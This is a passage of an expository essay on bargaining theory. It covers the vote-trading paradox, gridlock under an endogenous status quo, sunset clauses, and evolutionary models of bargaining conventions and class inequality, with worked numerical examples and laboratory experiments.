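The proof is easiest to follow with two traders. A member's score is the sum of the ballots they hold, each weighted by the points they have at stake on that motion. Alice starts with one ballot on each motion and a score of 14. When she gives Ben her ballot on motion 2, where she has 1 point at stake, and takes his on motion 1, where she has 3, her score rises to 16. A trade with Clara raises it to 18. Because the number of ballots is fixed, scores can't rise forever, so exchanges between two people must end, provided they leave out ballots that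 make no difference to the result. In larger groups, a member may accept a lower score because of what the others in the group are doing, so trading can cycle. Casella and Palfrey had to show that trading can always leave such a cycle.

They also proved that a stable outcome is Pareto optimal if coalitions of any size may form. If some other outcome were better for everyone, the whole committee could agree to trade for it, so the original outcome would not have been stable. The result fails if only pairs can trade, because the whole committee can't then make a deal together.

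The example of Alice, Ben and Clara shows the difference. After their three trades, the sponsor of each motion holds two ballots on it, and the member it hurts by 3 points holds the third. Any two of them could at best break even by trading again, so if only pairs can deal, each member stays at −2.

Acting together, all three would undo the trades, because that raises each of them from −2 to 0. But if they just return the ballots to their original holders, they are back at the start, and Alice and Ben can trade again. Casella and Macé point out the same cycle in Riker and Brams's version.

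They can avoid the circle by passing the extra ballots to someone else. Suppose each sponsor gives one ballot on each motion to the member who would lose 3 points if it passed. That member then holds two of the three ballots and can defeat the motion alone. All six motions fail, everyone gets 0, and no pair can do better than break even. This allocation is stable, and its outcome is Pareto optimal.

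Another stable allocation is worse for Clara. Before anyone else has traded, Alice and Ben could make a single deal covering all six motions. Alice takes both their ballots on the motion she sponsors with Ben as partner, and Ben takes both on the motion he sponsors with Alice as partner. On each of the other four, both ballots go to whichever of them would lose 3 points if the motion passed. Motions 1 and 2 pass and the others fail, so Alice and Ben have 2 points each and Clara has −6. Clara still holds a ballot on every motion, but she has nothing to offer because her ballots matter only on motions where Alice or Ben already has the result they want, and neither would give that up for nothing.

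This outcome is Pareto optimal too, because no change would help Clara without hurting Alice or Ben. She would have been better off with the paradox, where she lost only 2 points. Casella and Palfrey's theorem shows that a committee can avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone, but it doesn't rule out harm to a member whom the others leave out.

### What a majority wanted

A committee may have no Condorcet winner. Alice, Ben and Clara have none, because whatever the result, two of them would prefer a different one. R. E. Park showed in 1967 that if there is a Condorcet winner, it must be the result of sincere voting. If any motion is decided against the wishes of its own majority, that majority would prefer to reverse only that motion, so the result cannot be the one that beats all others. Vote trading can therefore never take a committee to a Condorcet winner that sincere voting would have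 missed. At best, it keeps the committee at the sincere result or returns it there.

In a committee of three, any two members are a majority, so nobody can find a willing partner for a trade away from the Condorcet winner. Koehler suggested that this was true in general, and that members trade only where majority preferences form a cycle. Miller (1977), in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, showed that this claim does not hold for larger committees. With five members, two can gain from a trade that the other three oppose, as in McKelvey and Ordeshook's game with bills A and B.

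In an example from Casella and Palfrey, such trades leave the committee permanently away from its Condorcet winner. Five members vote on three motions. The last two columns of the table give their totals at the beginning and end.

| Member | A | B | C | All three pass | Only A passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4 | +1 | −3 | +2 | +4 |
| Second | −7 | +1 | +4 | −2 | −7 |
| Third | +1 | −4 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
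| Fourth | −1 | +4 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Fifth | +4 | −1 | +2 | +5 | +4 |

Sincere voting passes all three motions, which is the Condorcet winner. The second and third members then swap ballots to defeat A and B, and the fourth and fifth swap ballots to pass both again. Finally, the first and third swap ballots to defeat B and C, and trading stops with only A passed. Three of the five members were better off at the start, and the committee's total has fallen from 5 points to 1. Those three can't restore the original outcome because the third member now holds three of the five ballots on B. Casella and Palfrey proved that trading always reaches the Condorcet winner, where one exists, if there are only three members or only two motions, but they could not guarantee this in other cases.

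### Trading over a computer

Casella and Palfrey (2021) ran an experiment, reported in *Trading Votes for Votes*, to test whether people trade as the theory assumes. The figures that follow are from their 2017 working paper. At Columbia University, 85 students in committees of five voted on two or three motions. Each screen showed how many points every member had at stake and what the outcome would be if the committee voted at once. Members could trade only in pairs, offering a ballot on one motion for a ballot on another. They usually had three minutes, with a short extension after each trade.

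The students made 501 trades in 191 rounds. In 76% of the rounds with two motions and 64% of those with three, no pair had a profitable trade left when trading stopped. In the model, every trade gives both traders an immediate gain, but only 17% to 26% of the students' trades did so, depending on the game, and more than 40% changed nobody's points. The most common final result in every game was the one that sincere voting would have produced.

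Casella and Palfrey think caution may be part of the reason. The students tended to collect ballots on the motions that mattered most to them, even when the extra ballots made no immediate difference. Once one side has ballots to spare, a single swap can no longer reverse the result, which blocks many of the trades that would harm outsiders. In the six-motion committee, everyone would be spared the three harmful trades if the member with most to lose from each motion held two ballots on it from the beginning. Unlike the students, members in the model don't take this precaution, because it brings no immediate gain.

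That is mildly encouraging, although random swapping also leaves many results unchanged, and much of the trading looked random. The experiment was also about whether and where trading settles down, so McKelvey and Ordeshook's eighteen trials remain more direct evidence of how often everyone loses.

### When to expect the paradox

Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient, and that nobody has found benefits from it that hold under different assumptions. They count Riker and Brams's finding that vote trading can leave everyone worse off among the few undisputed results in the field. That finding establishes only that this can happen, however, and in 2012 Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey noted that no theory clearly identified when to expect it.

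Riker and Brams's favourable view of occasional trading depends on the harm to outsiders being modest. Suppose just one of the three pairs, chosen at random, trades at each meeting of the six-motion committee. A member gains 2 points in two meetings out of three and loses 6 in the other, an average loss of two-thirds of a point per meeting. Trading less often reduces the damage in this example but does not turn it into a benefit.

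The way a committee groups its decisions also affects the outcome. Alice, Ben and Clara would unanimously reject all six motions if they had to vote on them together. But a package protects them only if it contains everything. Casella and Macé describe an example by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia in which each of three members has a favourite project, worth 3 points to that member and −2 to each of the others. A single vote on all three projects would fail, because everyone would lose 1 point. A chair who wants the projects to pass can split each of them in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. Every bill gives two members half a point each and takes 2 points from the third, so all three bills pass without any vote trading, and everyone loses 1 point overall.

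Foresight does not guarantee a good outcome. In one version of the theory, traders look ahead to where a chain of trades will end and take part only if they prefer that result to the one in force when they trade. Casella and Macé report that these traders may never reach a stable outcome, and that they can never return to the Condorcet winner once they have left it, because whoever made the first trade would have gained nothing. They add that other ways of modelling foresight might give better results. A unanimity rule does not always prevent the paradox either, as Uslaner and Davis (1975) found in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*.

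The danger is probably greatest in a large assembly that votes separately on many narrow measures by close margins. Its members deal with each other often enough to keep promises between pairs, but getting everyone into a single negotiation is hard, which is why Riker and Brams expected most trades to involve only two people. The paradox is much less of a danger in a small committee that settles all its business in one agreement, though in a committee of three, two members may still combine against the third.

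## The view that fear of the next negotiation blocks agreement in this one

Vote trading harms people outside the deal. Negotiations can also fail when everyone affected takes part and would gain from a proposal today, because some of them fear they could never undo it. This can happen when the status quo is endogenous, meaning that whatever the parties agree on stays in force until they agree on something else. Most laws work this way, as do many treaties and labour contracts.

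### An emergency measure that outlives the emergency

Suppose parties A and B govern in coalition, and each can veto any change of policy. There are two periods, a crisis now and normal times afterwards. An emergency spending programme is worth 2 points to A and 1 to B during the crisis, but 1 to A and −3 to B in normal times. Without the programme, both parties get 0.

If A and B adopt the programme, A will veto its repeal in the second period, because A still gains from it. B would gain 1 point now and lose 3 later, so B refuses. Both end up with nothing, although a programme that lasted only as long as the crisis would have given A 2 points and B 1. The outcome is unwanted in the strict sense. If later points count as much as present ones, B refuses whenever the chance of a return to normal is more than one in three.

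A could promise to allow repeal, but B has no reason to believe it, since A will later gain by breaking the promise. An expiry date, or *sunset clause*, solves the problem because the law lapses after one period whether or not A agrees.

Payments between A and B would also solve the problem. In normal times B would pay up to 3 points to get rid of the programme, and A would accept anything above 1. A could pay B in advance for agreeing to the programme. Coase's rancher and farmer made this kind of bargain. But *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) points out that such payments are rare in politics. Contracts to repeal a law when circumstances change are also rare, partly because no neutral third party can verify the change and enforce the agreement.

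### Voting to protect a starting point

In this example, A always wants the programme, so A will obviously block its repeal. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) studied a less obvious case, in which either party may at times prefer either policy. They found that the parties disagree more often than they would if the status quo were fixed. Conservatives who see the need for more spending in a recession may still oppose it, fearing that liberals will block cuts when the economy recovers. Liberals who see the need for cuts in a boom may oppose them, fearing that conservatives will block new spending in the next recession.

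Dziuda and Loeper's 2011 draft sets out the model in full. In each period, two parties, A and B, vote for high or low spending. If they vote the same way, they get that policy, and otherwise the last period's policy continues. A party whose current taste for high spending is x gets x points if spending is high and −x if it is low. Tastes change from period to period, but A's x is always higher than B's. In the simplest version, each period's changes are independent of earlier ones.

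Let V(high) and V(low) be the total a party expects from all later periods if spending is high or low when they begin, and let δ again be what a point next period is worth today. The party votes for high spending if

x + δV(high) > −x + δV(low).

This is the same as saying that x must exceed a cutoff, c, where

c = (δ/2) × [V(low) − V(high)].

A party that did not care about the future would have a cutoff of 0 and vote for the spending level it currently prefers. A party with a negative cutoff sometimes votes for high spending even when it currently prefers low spending, because it wants high spending to be the starting point for the next negotiation.

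The starting point matters next period only if the parties then vote differently, since otherwise they get the policy they both voted for. If they do vote differently, a party that starts from low spending gets −x instead of x, and also carries low spending into the following period. The total difference is −2x + δ[V(low) − V(high)], which equals 2(c − x). Each party's cutoff therefore satisfies

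c = δ × E[(c − x) × D],

where E means the average over everything that might happen next period, and D is 1 if the votes differ and 0 if they agree. Both cutoffs affect how often the votes differ, so the two parties' equations have to be solved together.

The equation includes only the periods in which the parties vote differently. Even if both usually like high spending, A wants it and B doesn't when they disagree. A's cutoff is therefore negative and B's is positive. B defends low spending even though it prefers high spending on average.

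Suppose A's average taste is 1, B's is 0.01, and δ is 0.95, and the same standard normal shock shifts both tastes in each period. Their preferences conflict in about 34% of periods. Solving the two equations gives cutoffs of about −3.44 for A and 1.11 for B, so their votes conflict in about 86% of periods. The 2011 draft gives cutoffs of −1.25 and 0.8 for this case, but these do not satisfy its own equation, because putting them into the right-hand side gives about −1.41 and 0.83.

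### How disagreement feeds on itself

The feedback is easiest to follow in Dziuda and Loeper's 2010 draft, where the game has a last period. In that period the parties have no later starting point to protect, so they vote honestly. One period earlier, each knows that they may disagree in the last period, so it votes with a slight bias towards the policy it would then want in force. That bias makes disagreement more likely in the second-to-last period, which gives both parties a stronger reason for bias in the period before it. The calculation gives these results for the same example.

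| Periods left | A's cutoff | B's cutoff | Votes conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 34% |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 43% |
| 3 | −0.30 | 0.24 | 49% |
| 10 | −0.95 | 0.62 | 70% |
| No last period | −3.44 | 1.11 | 86% |

When both parties face the same shock, a short formula gives the size of the effect. If g is the real gap between their tastes and P is the probability that their votes conflict, subtracting one cutoff equation from the other shows that they vote as if the gap were

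g/(1 − δP).

An increase in P widens this apparent gap, which raises P further. Here the real gap is 0.99, but the parties vote as if it were about 5.5.

With a cutoff of −3.44, A votes for low spending about once in 220,000 periods. B votes for high spending about once in seven, so the parties soon adopt high spending and then almost never leave it. Yet in 16% of periods both would prefer low spending. An observer who saw only their votes would take them for bitter opponents. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* likewise notes that real legislators' voting records may not accurately represent their views.

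### Complete gridlock

The bias grows with patience and with the distance between the parties' preferences. In *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, Dziuda and Loeper (2018) found that it also grows with the degree of consensus the rules require. Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that under certain conditions the parties never agree, and that this can happen even if their preferences are arbitrarily similar, provided they are patient enough.

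For example, suppose A's average taste is 0.1, B's is −0.1 and δ is 0.99. Their preferences conflict in only 8% of periods. In one equilibrium they vote almost honestly, and their votes conflict in 9% of periods.

In another equilibrium, each party expects the other never to give way. If B always votes for low spending, A can expect whichever policy is in force next period to last forever. High spending is worth 0.1 a period to A on average and low spending −0.1, so having high rather than low spending in force is worth 0.2 in every future period, or 0.2 × δ/(1 − δ) = 19.8 points today. A will therefore vote for low spending only if it gains more than 19.8 points immediately, which requires a shock ten standard deviations from the average. The same reasoning applies to B with the policies reversed. As a result, the parties never agree to change the policy, even though they want the same one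 92% of the time.

Both would be better off in the first equilibrium. In their drafts, Dziuda and Loeper concentrate on equilibria like that one, which have the least bias, partly because a game with a distant last period leads to them. In the 2011 draft, they prove that even the least biased equilibrium approaches complete gridlock as δ approaches 1, if the parties' preferences are far enough apart. With average tastes equally far above and below zero and the same normal shock, the threshold is about 0.34 on each side, where preferences conflict in roughly 27% of periods.

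The parties must also favour different policies on average. When B's average taste was 0.01, B still preferred permanent high spending to permanent low spending, so it could not have held out forever.

### Whether the parties remember

Dziuda and Loeper assume that parties vote according to present circumstances and ignore how the others behaved in the past. This rules out the threats that two patient countries can use to keep each other's tariffs low. They defend the assumption by arguing that legislators come and go, so the institution may lack the memory that more complicated strategies need.

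The gridlock result depends heavily on the assumption that legislators ignore the past. *Dynamic Legislative Policy Making under Adverse Selection* (2018) also examines legislators whose preferences change over time, but lets them take the past into account. Under fairly mild conditions, some equilibria give them almost as much as they would get by committing in advance to a sensible rule for choosing policy. Experiments on repeated bargaining by Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2016) cast doubt on theories in which people ignore history. The behaviour they observed could be explained by letting people respond only to whoever had most recently departed from the expected pattern.

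These results suggest that complete gridlock is a danger for patient negotiators but not their usual outcome. But memory does not help with the emergency programme. A wants the programme in good times and bad, so once it is in force, A needs nothing more from B on that issue. B then has nothing to withhold if A breaks a promise to repeal it. B's fear is most justified when the other side will never want to reverse the change.

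Partial agreements may also help. Acharya and Ortner (2017) modelled policy reform as a search for proposals that both sides can accept. In their model, gridlock occurs because moderate policies are hard to find. Early agreements determine the long-run outcome, but they can gradually bring the parties closer to a Pareto optimal result.

### Choosing a worse policy because it is easier to repeal

In Dziuda and Loeper's model, the parties can only accept or refuse a given change. Austen-Smith and colleagues let the parties choose between two ways of making the change, one of which is worse for both parties in all circumstances. They show that the parties may choose the worse one because it will be easier to get rid of.

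Suppose, for example, that the emergency programme also has a clumsy version, with so much paperwork that A would rather have no programme in normal times than keep it.

| | A, crisis | B, crisis | A, normal | B, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient programme | 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Clumsy programme | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −3.25 |

Suppose the second period has a 40% chance of being normal, and each party is equally likely to make the only proposal in that period. If the crisis continues, both will want the efficient programme whatever they did before, so only the normal case matters for the comparison. B still refuses the efficient programme now, because its net expected gain from accepting it is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2.

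If the clumsy programme is in force when normal times return, both parties want to replace it. B would propose having no programme, and A would accept. A would propose the efficient programme, and B would accept because it is slightly less bad than the clumsy one. B therefore has only a 20% chance of losing 3 points, and expects 0.75 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.15, from adopting the clumsy programme now. A expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.7. Both prefer the clumsy programme to doing nothing, so they adopt it and are better off for having that option, even though each considers another available programme better.

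Austen-Smith and colleagues extended the argument to negotiations with no last period. The worse policy has to be bad enough for its main supporter to abandon it in some circumstances, but not so bad that the other party refuses it at the start. It appeals most to parties who disagree moderately, because parties who are very close will usually agree on when to repeal the efficient policy, and parties who are very far apart will often disagree about repealing either version. The worse policy is also more attractive when conditions change quickly, because the parties don't expect to live with it for long.

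Economists generally recommend a tax on pollution over detailed rules for polluters, but the Republican Party blocked market-based climate policy under President Obama. Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest that some Republicans may have expected rules to be easier to repeal than a tax. They quote Jim Manzi, a conservative commentator who called a carbon tax "a one-way door" in 2008, so at least one participant in the debate reasoned this way. The case fits the model imperfectly because the Obama administration introduced the resulting power-plant rules on its own, while in the model both sides have to consent.

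Their example from public finance fits better. Suppose a government has to reduce its deficit, and spending cuts would harm the economy less than higher taxes. A left-wing party may still insist on higher taxes, because the right will readily lower them after the crisis but may refuse to restore spending. Austen-Smith and colleagues cite research in which deficit reductions based on spending cuts lasted longer than those based on tax increases, as their theory predicts. They acknowledge that economists still dispute these findings. The pattern could also appear if governments that cut spending were more determined to keep deficits low.

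Gridlock in a real legislature is weak evidence for any of these models because it also has other causes. Ortner (2017) showed in *A theory of political gridlock* that it can arise when an election is near and the parties are about equally popular. Experiments can at least exclude elections as a cause.

### An experiment with a moving status quo

In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, Nunnari (2021) had groups of three people repeatedly divide a fixed sum. In each round, one member proposed a division. It passed if one particular member, the veto player, and at least one other member supported it. Otherwise the group repeated the previous round's division.

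In the equilibrium that Nunnari analysed, the veto player eventually gets almost everything. Suppose the current division of 100 points is 50 for the veto player, 50 for Ann and nothing for Bob, and δ is 0.75. If the veto player makes the next proposal, it offers Bob 25 points and Ann nothing, and keeps 75. Bob has a reason to refuse, because if the old division continued he might later get to propose and take Ann's 50. Once the veto player has 75, Ann and Bob have only 25 left to take from each other, and Bob accepts 25 points now as compensation for that loss. The next time the veto player proposes, it offers Ann 12.5 points and keeps 87.5. If Ann and Bob cared only about the current round, whichever of them had nothing would accept almost nothing, and the veto player would get almost everything with its first proposal.

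The experiment broadly confirmed this pattern. The veto player's share rose gradually, and more slowly in groups with a stronger incentive to consider future rounds. When a veto player's proposal passed in these more patient groups, the veto player gained an average of 7.7 units and the partner 9.0, compared with 12.8 and 5.8 in less patient groups. Only divisions that gave most of the money to the veto player were stable, although divisions persisted more than the theory predicted.

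People in the experiment evidently do demand something in return for giving up a good starting point, as all these models assume. The experiment does not test Dziuda and Loeper's gridlock result, because everyone wants the same thing, more money, in every round. The final division is also largely what the veto player was aiming for. The members also could not talk freely, which may matter. Nunnari cites Baron and colleagues (2017), who found that communication changed the prevailing idea of a fair division.

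### What expiry dates can and can't do

Some governments already use expiry dates. The United Kingdom's income tax lapses every year unless Parliament renews it. In their 2011 draft, Dziuda and Loeper count 24 American states with laws that automatically close certain public agencies unless legislators vote to keep them. Many provisions of the federal Patriot Act of 2001 had four-year limits, but most federal laws have no expiry date.

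If every agreement expires after one period and policy returns to a fixed fallback, today's vote doesn't affect tomorrow's starting point, so each party votes for the policy it currently prefers. The 2011 draft proves that a well-chosen fallback gives the parties at least as much in total as an endogenous status quo. But the parties may disagree about which fallback to choose. The table shows their average points per period in the earlier example, where A's average taste for high spending was 1 and B's was 0.01.

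| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Last agreement continues, with high spending in force | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Policy returns to high spending each period | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| Policy returns to low spending each period | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Both parties gain if spending cuts expire, so that policy always returns to high spending. An ordinary sunset clause makes spending programmes expire instead, so policy returns to low spending. This also raises the parties' combined payoff, but A would lose and so would veto it, while B prefers it to either of the other rules. Dziuda and Loeper suspect that negotiations over such rules may be biased in the same way as negotiations over policy, which would help explain why automatic expiry is rare even though it could make the parties better off in total.

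A single fallback can also become outdated. The 2011 draft gives an example in which conditions rarely change. An endogenous status quo can do slightly better in that case, because the parties soon agree on a policy that suits the new conditions, which stays in force while those conditions last. Legislators could instead tie the fallback to something measurable. Sweden and France, for instance, link pension benefits and the retirement age to life expectancy. This works only if the parties can find a measure that tracks the circumstances they care about and agree on it in advance.

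Expiry dates also create work, because a crisis can outlast the clause and legislators then have to vote again even if nobody has changed their mind. An inefficient policy needs a new vote only when circumstances call for its repeal. Austen-Smith and colleagues note that legislators often extend temporary laws, either because people who benefit press for it or because changing the laws takes effort. If B expects an extension, the expiry date gives B much less reason to agree. Austen-Smith and colleagues report an example in which legislators may choose the inefficient policy even when they can add an expiry date to the efficient one at no cost.

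## The view that early bargains become norms nobody chose

In another family of models, negotiators look only at past bargains instead of worrying about future rounds. Each expects the other side to behave as similar people have before, and asks for whatever would have earned the most against that past behaviour. A few stubborn or lucky demands early on can then determine what everybody asks for later. The result is a *convention*, a pattern that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Most writers in this tradition call it a norm.

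### Young's model of precedent

The economist H. Peyton Young formalized the idea in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993). Suppose that landlords and tenants divide harvests. In each period, one landlord meets one tenant. Each looks at a sample of earlier bargains, works out which demand would have done best against it, and demands that percentage of the harvest without knowing what the other will demand. Occasionally, someone demands something else by mistake. If the demands add up to 100 percent or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

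Those mistakes decide which conventions last. Suppose custom gives landlords x% of the harvest, and a few tenants demand one point more than usual. A landlord who insists on x gets nothing from those tenants, while one who settles for x − 1 gets it from everyone. If e is the share of greedy demands in the landlord's sample, giving way pays when

x − 1 > x(1 − e), or e > 1/x.

By the same reasoning, a tenant gives way when the share of greedy landlords exceeds 1/(100 − x).

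The side with more to lose from a failed bargain therefore yields sooner. The side that looks at more bargains yields later, because it takes more mistakes to make up the same proportion of a larger sample. Suppose landlords look at 200 bargains and tenants at 100. At an even split, a landlord gives way after seeing more than four greedy demands in the sample, and a tenant after seeing more than two. Mistakes tend to move the custom in the landlords' favour until they get two-thirds, where either side gives way after seeing more than three. If landlords look at a bargains and tenants at b, the most durable share for landlords is a/(a + b), provided that an extra point of the harvest is always worth the same to them.

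*The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017) explains that Young proved a general version of this result for demands that can vary in very small steps. If people within a group remember different amounts, the outcome depends on whoever remembers least. The tenants in this example do badly because they keep worse records, not because they are less patient or less skilled.

### Three possible demands

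In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated whole societies of negotiators, called agents, on a computer. Each agent can ask for only 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. The table shows what an agent gets.

| Agent's demand | Opponent demands 30 | Opponent demands 50 | Opponent demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (low) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 (medium) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
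| 70 (high) | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The computer pairs agents at random, so that each plays about once per period. An agent remembers what its last few opponents demanded and treats those demands as a forecast of the next one. Let h be the remembered share of high demands and l the remembered share of low ones. The agent then expects to earn

- 30 from a low demand, which always succeeds,
- 50(1 − h) from a medium demand, which fails only against a high one,
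- 70l from a high demand, which succeeds only against a low one.

An agent whose last ten opponents made five high, three medium and two low demands expects 30 from a low demand, 25 from a medium one and 14 from a high one, so it asks for 30. If the ten had made two high, five medium and three low demands, it would expect 30, 40 and 21, and ask for 50. A low demand beats a medium one when more than 2/5 of recent opponents made high demands, and a high demand beats a low one when more than 3/7 made low demands. A small part of the time, the agent instead picks one of the three demands at random.

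After 80 periods in one run with 100 agents, each remembering ten opponents, almost everyone was asking for half. Agents who have mostly met medium demands expect to meet more, so they make medium demands themselves, which sustains the convention.

### A society that can't learn to share

From a different starting point, the same rules led to a society that Axtell and colleagues call fractious. After 150 periods, some agents were demanding 70% of the pie and others 30%, individuals often switched between the two, and hardly anyone demanded half. The average share was only about a quarter of the pie, because two agents who both demand 70% get nothing, and two who both demand 30% leave 40% unclaimed.

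The formulas show why no agent gains by changing its demand alone. Suppose three agents in seven make low demands and the other four make high ones. A high demand then earns 70 × 3/7 = 30, the same as a low demand. This payoff is slightly more than the quarter that the simulation produced. Asking for half would earn only 50 × 3/7, or about 21. A medium demand is worthwhile only if others have already begun to make them, so an agent that has never met one will never find it best to make one.

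This outcome is unwanted in the sense that every agent would do better if they all asked for half. It lasted for more than a billion periods.

### What a meaningless label can do

Axtell and colleagues then divided the 100 agents into two equal groups, dark and light. The colours did not affect the pie or the agents' abilities, but agents could see them and kept a separate record for each colour. All agents remembered 20 opponents and picked at random 20% of the time.

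In one run, nearly all agents were sharing equally after 150 periods, within the groups and between them. In another, agents shared equally within each group after 225 periods, but dark agents demanded 70 from light ones, who asked for 30. In a third run, the dark agents again took 70 from the light ones and shared equally among themselves, while the light agents failed to agree with each other on how to share.

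A single population can't settle on a 70 to 30 split, because two identical agents can't tell which of them should get the 70. Agents of different colours can use colour to decide. Once the pattern of dark agents getting 70 exists, each side's expectations are correct. A light agent that asked a dark one for half would usually get nothing, and a dark agent that asked for half would lose 20 points.

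Each agent in the simulation acted only to get a good result from its next bargain, so the convention about colour is unintended. But it isn't unwanted in the strict sense, because the two shares use up the whole pie. The split is therefore Pareto optimal, as the equal split is, and efficiency gives no reason to change it.

### Why equality wins only in the very long run

Axtell and colleagues showed that equal sharing is the most durable convention if errors are rare, memories are long and the population is much larger than the number of opponents each agent remembers. This is because some conventions take more errors to undo than others.

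An agent used to equal sharing switches to a low demand only when more than 2/5 of its remembered opponents demanded 70. A dark agent used to getting 70 from light agents has a lower threshold. If a share e of the light agents it remembers mistakenly demanded 50, a high demand earns 70(1 − e) and a medium demand earns 50, so it switches when e is above 2/7. Because 2/7 is less than 2/5, mistaken demands undo the unequal convention more easily than the equal one. Over an extremely long period, society spends most of its time sharing equally.

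A convention can last an extremely long time before random choices overturn it. Suppose agents pick at random 10% of the time, so that they make any particular wrong demand once in 30 bargains. A dark agent that remembers ten opponents needs three mistaken medium demands in its memory before it switches, and the chance of that at a given moment is about 1 in 270. If it remembers 20, it needs about six, and the chance falls to roughly 1 in 25,000. Even then, only one agent has switched, and the convention collapses only if enough others do too.

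The wait therefore grows exponentially with memory and with the size of the population. Axtell and colleagues measured how long ten agents took to get from the quarrelsome state to equal sharing when they picked at random 10% of the time. It took more than 100,000 periods on average when agents remembered 13 opponents, and about a million when they remembered 18. At one negotiation a day, a million periods is more than 2,700 years. They did not measure how long the 70 to 30 split lasts, because societies left it too rarely, even with small groups and short memories.

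Such patterns also last in other models of learning, but they do not always appear from nothing. *Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2017) used the same three demands, but its agents kept a running average of their earnings from each demand instead of a list of their opponents' past actions. The agents' initial leanings largely determined where they ended up, and Weisbuch concluded that the model explains how existing discrimination grows and persists rather than how classes emerge. A single population could also get stuck with everyone asking for 30, because agents satisfied with a safe demand rarely try a higher one. When agents chose somewhat more randomly, equal sharing was the only one of these patterns left.

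Even the effect of classes on welfare depends on the model. In Oliveira (2023), *The emergence of social inequality*, agents also learn from their own earnings, but they bargain only with their neighbours and over pies that depend on their wealth. In this model, classes helped individuals get more of what they could from bargaining, and the poor benefited most.

### How learning quickly can be a disadvantage

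In the runs with dark and light agents, the groups were the same size and chance decided which came out ahead. The philosopher Justin Bruner showed that the odds change if one group is smaller. Suppose a workplace has 90 people from one group and 10 from another, and they bargain in random pairs. About 91% of a minority member's partners come from the other group, compared with 10% of a majority member's. Minority members therefore learn how to deal with the other group about nine times as fast.

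A group that learns quickly can end up with less because it gives way first. Before anyone has experience, all three demands are about equally likely. A low demand of L always succeeds, while a high demand of 100 − L succeeds only against a low one, about a third of the time. The low demand therefore earns more on average than the high one if L > (100 − L)/3, or L > 25. In that case the minority, which learns faster, soon learns to ask for little. The majority learns more slowly and later discovers that it can safely ask for more. Biologists had already found that a slowly evolving species can sometimes do better out of cooperation with a faster-evolving one, and called this the *Red King effect*.

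O'Connor and Bruner found that smaller minorities were more likely to end up at a disadvantage, although the groups in their models had the same skills, personalities and preferences. O'Connor tested the idea with agents like those of Axtell and colleagues. As the simple calculation suggests, the minority tended to lose when the low demand was 30, 40 or 45% of the pie, and to gain slightly when it was 10 or 20%. When the low demand was 45% and the majority was large enough, the majority almost always got the larger share.

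Which group does better depends on the details of the model. When O'Connor let agents choose among nine demands, from 10 to 90%, the minority did slightly better than the majority. When she made the agents averse to risk, the minority did worse. If agents were hostile, meaning inclined to demand the high share from the first member of the other group they met, fast learners got used to giving way. In one set of runs where the majority made up 90% of the population, increasing this hostility raised the majority's chance of getting the larger share from 20% to about 85%.

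*Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022) examined coercive bargaining, in which conflict carries a penalty. Majorities gained when the penalty was high, and minorities gained when it was low. The models therefore support the claim that group size alone can make a convention favor one group, but not a general rule that it favors the majority.

### Tests with people

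Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect on 112 people, in 14 sessions of eight. In each session the computer put two people in one group and six in the other, and paired people only across groups. Members of the small group played all 100 rounds, while members of the large group played about 33 each. In each round, each player chose 4 or 6 from a total of 10, and both got nothing if both chose 6. Nobody knew that there were groups, so prejudice could not affect the result. Everyone received $7 plus their average winnings from five randomly chosen rounds.

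In the first 20 rounds, the two groups chose 4 about equally often. In the last 20, the minority chose it 69% of the time and the majority 50%. If those choices were independent, the minority would earn about 3.7 a round and the majority about 4.1. The minority made more low demands than the majority in nine of the 14 sessions.

The result was statistically significant (p = 0.04, one-sided test), but Mohseni and colleagues describe it as suggestive rather than conclusive because the experiment, with only fourteen sessions, was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. Outcomes also varied widely, and in one session the majority made far more low demands than the minority.

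Their simulation also predicted that every group would settle on a convention in which one side always chose 6 and the other always chose 4, but only one session came close. Many members of the majority kept choosing 4 even when the minority would have let them take 6, perhaps out of caution or a dislike of getting more than their partner. Mohseni and colleagues had removed the option of an equal split because people in laboratory experiments are strongly drawn to it. This made the effect easier to see, but the experiment does not show whether the same people would have drifted into inequality if they could have shared equally.

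O'Connor also describes an experiment by Edoardo Gallo that tested a prediction closer to Young's. Gallo placed people in two networks, and members of one bargained with members of the other. People with more connections hear about more past bargains, so they should react less to any single demand. On average, the groups with fewer connections did get less.

### Farm leases in Illinois

A simulation can show that a process is enough to produce an unequal convention, but not that the process produced any particular one. Unlike real negotiators, the simulated agents can't talk, choose their partners or offer payments. They also don't plan ahead, so they can't use the threats that sustain cooperation between patient parties. Any of these abilities could break up a bad convention, so a real market where people have them is a harder test of the theory.

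*Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) examines 935 leases from a 1995 survey of Illinois farms. In each, a tenant farmed the land and gave the owner a fixed share of the crop. The farms were large, modern businesses that often dealt with several owners at once. Standard economic theory implies that the share should vary with soil quality, because a tenant on poor soil needs more of the crop to earn the same living.

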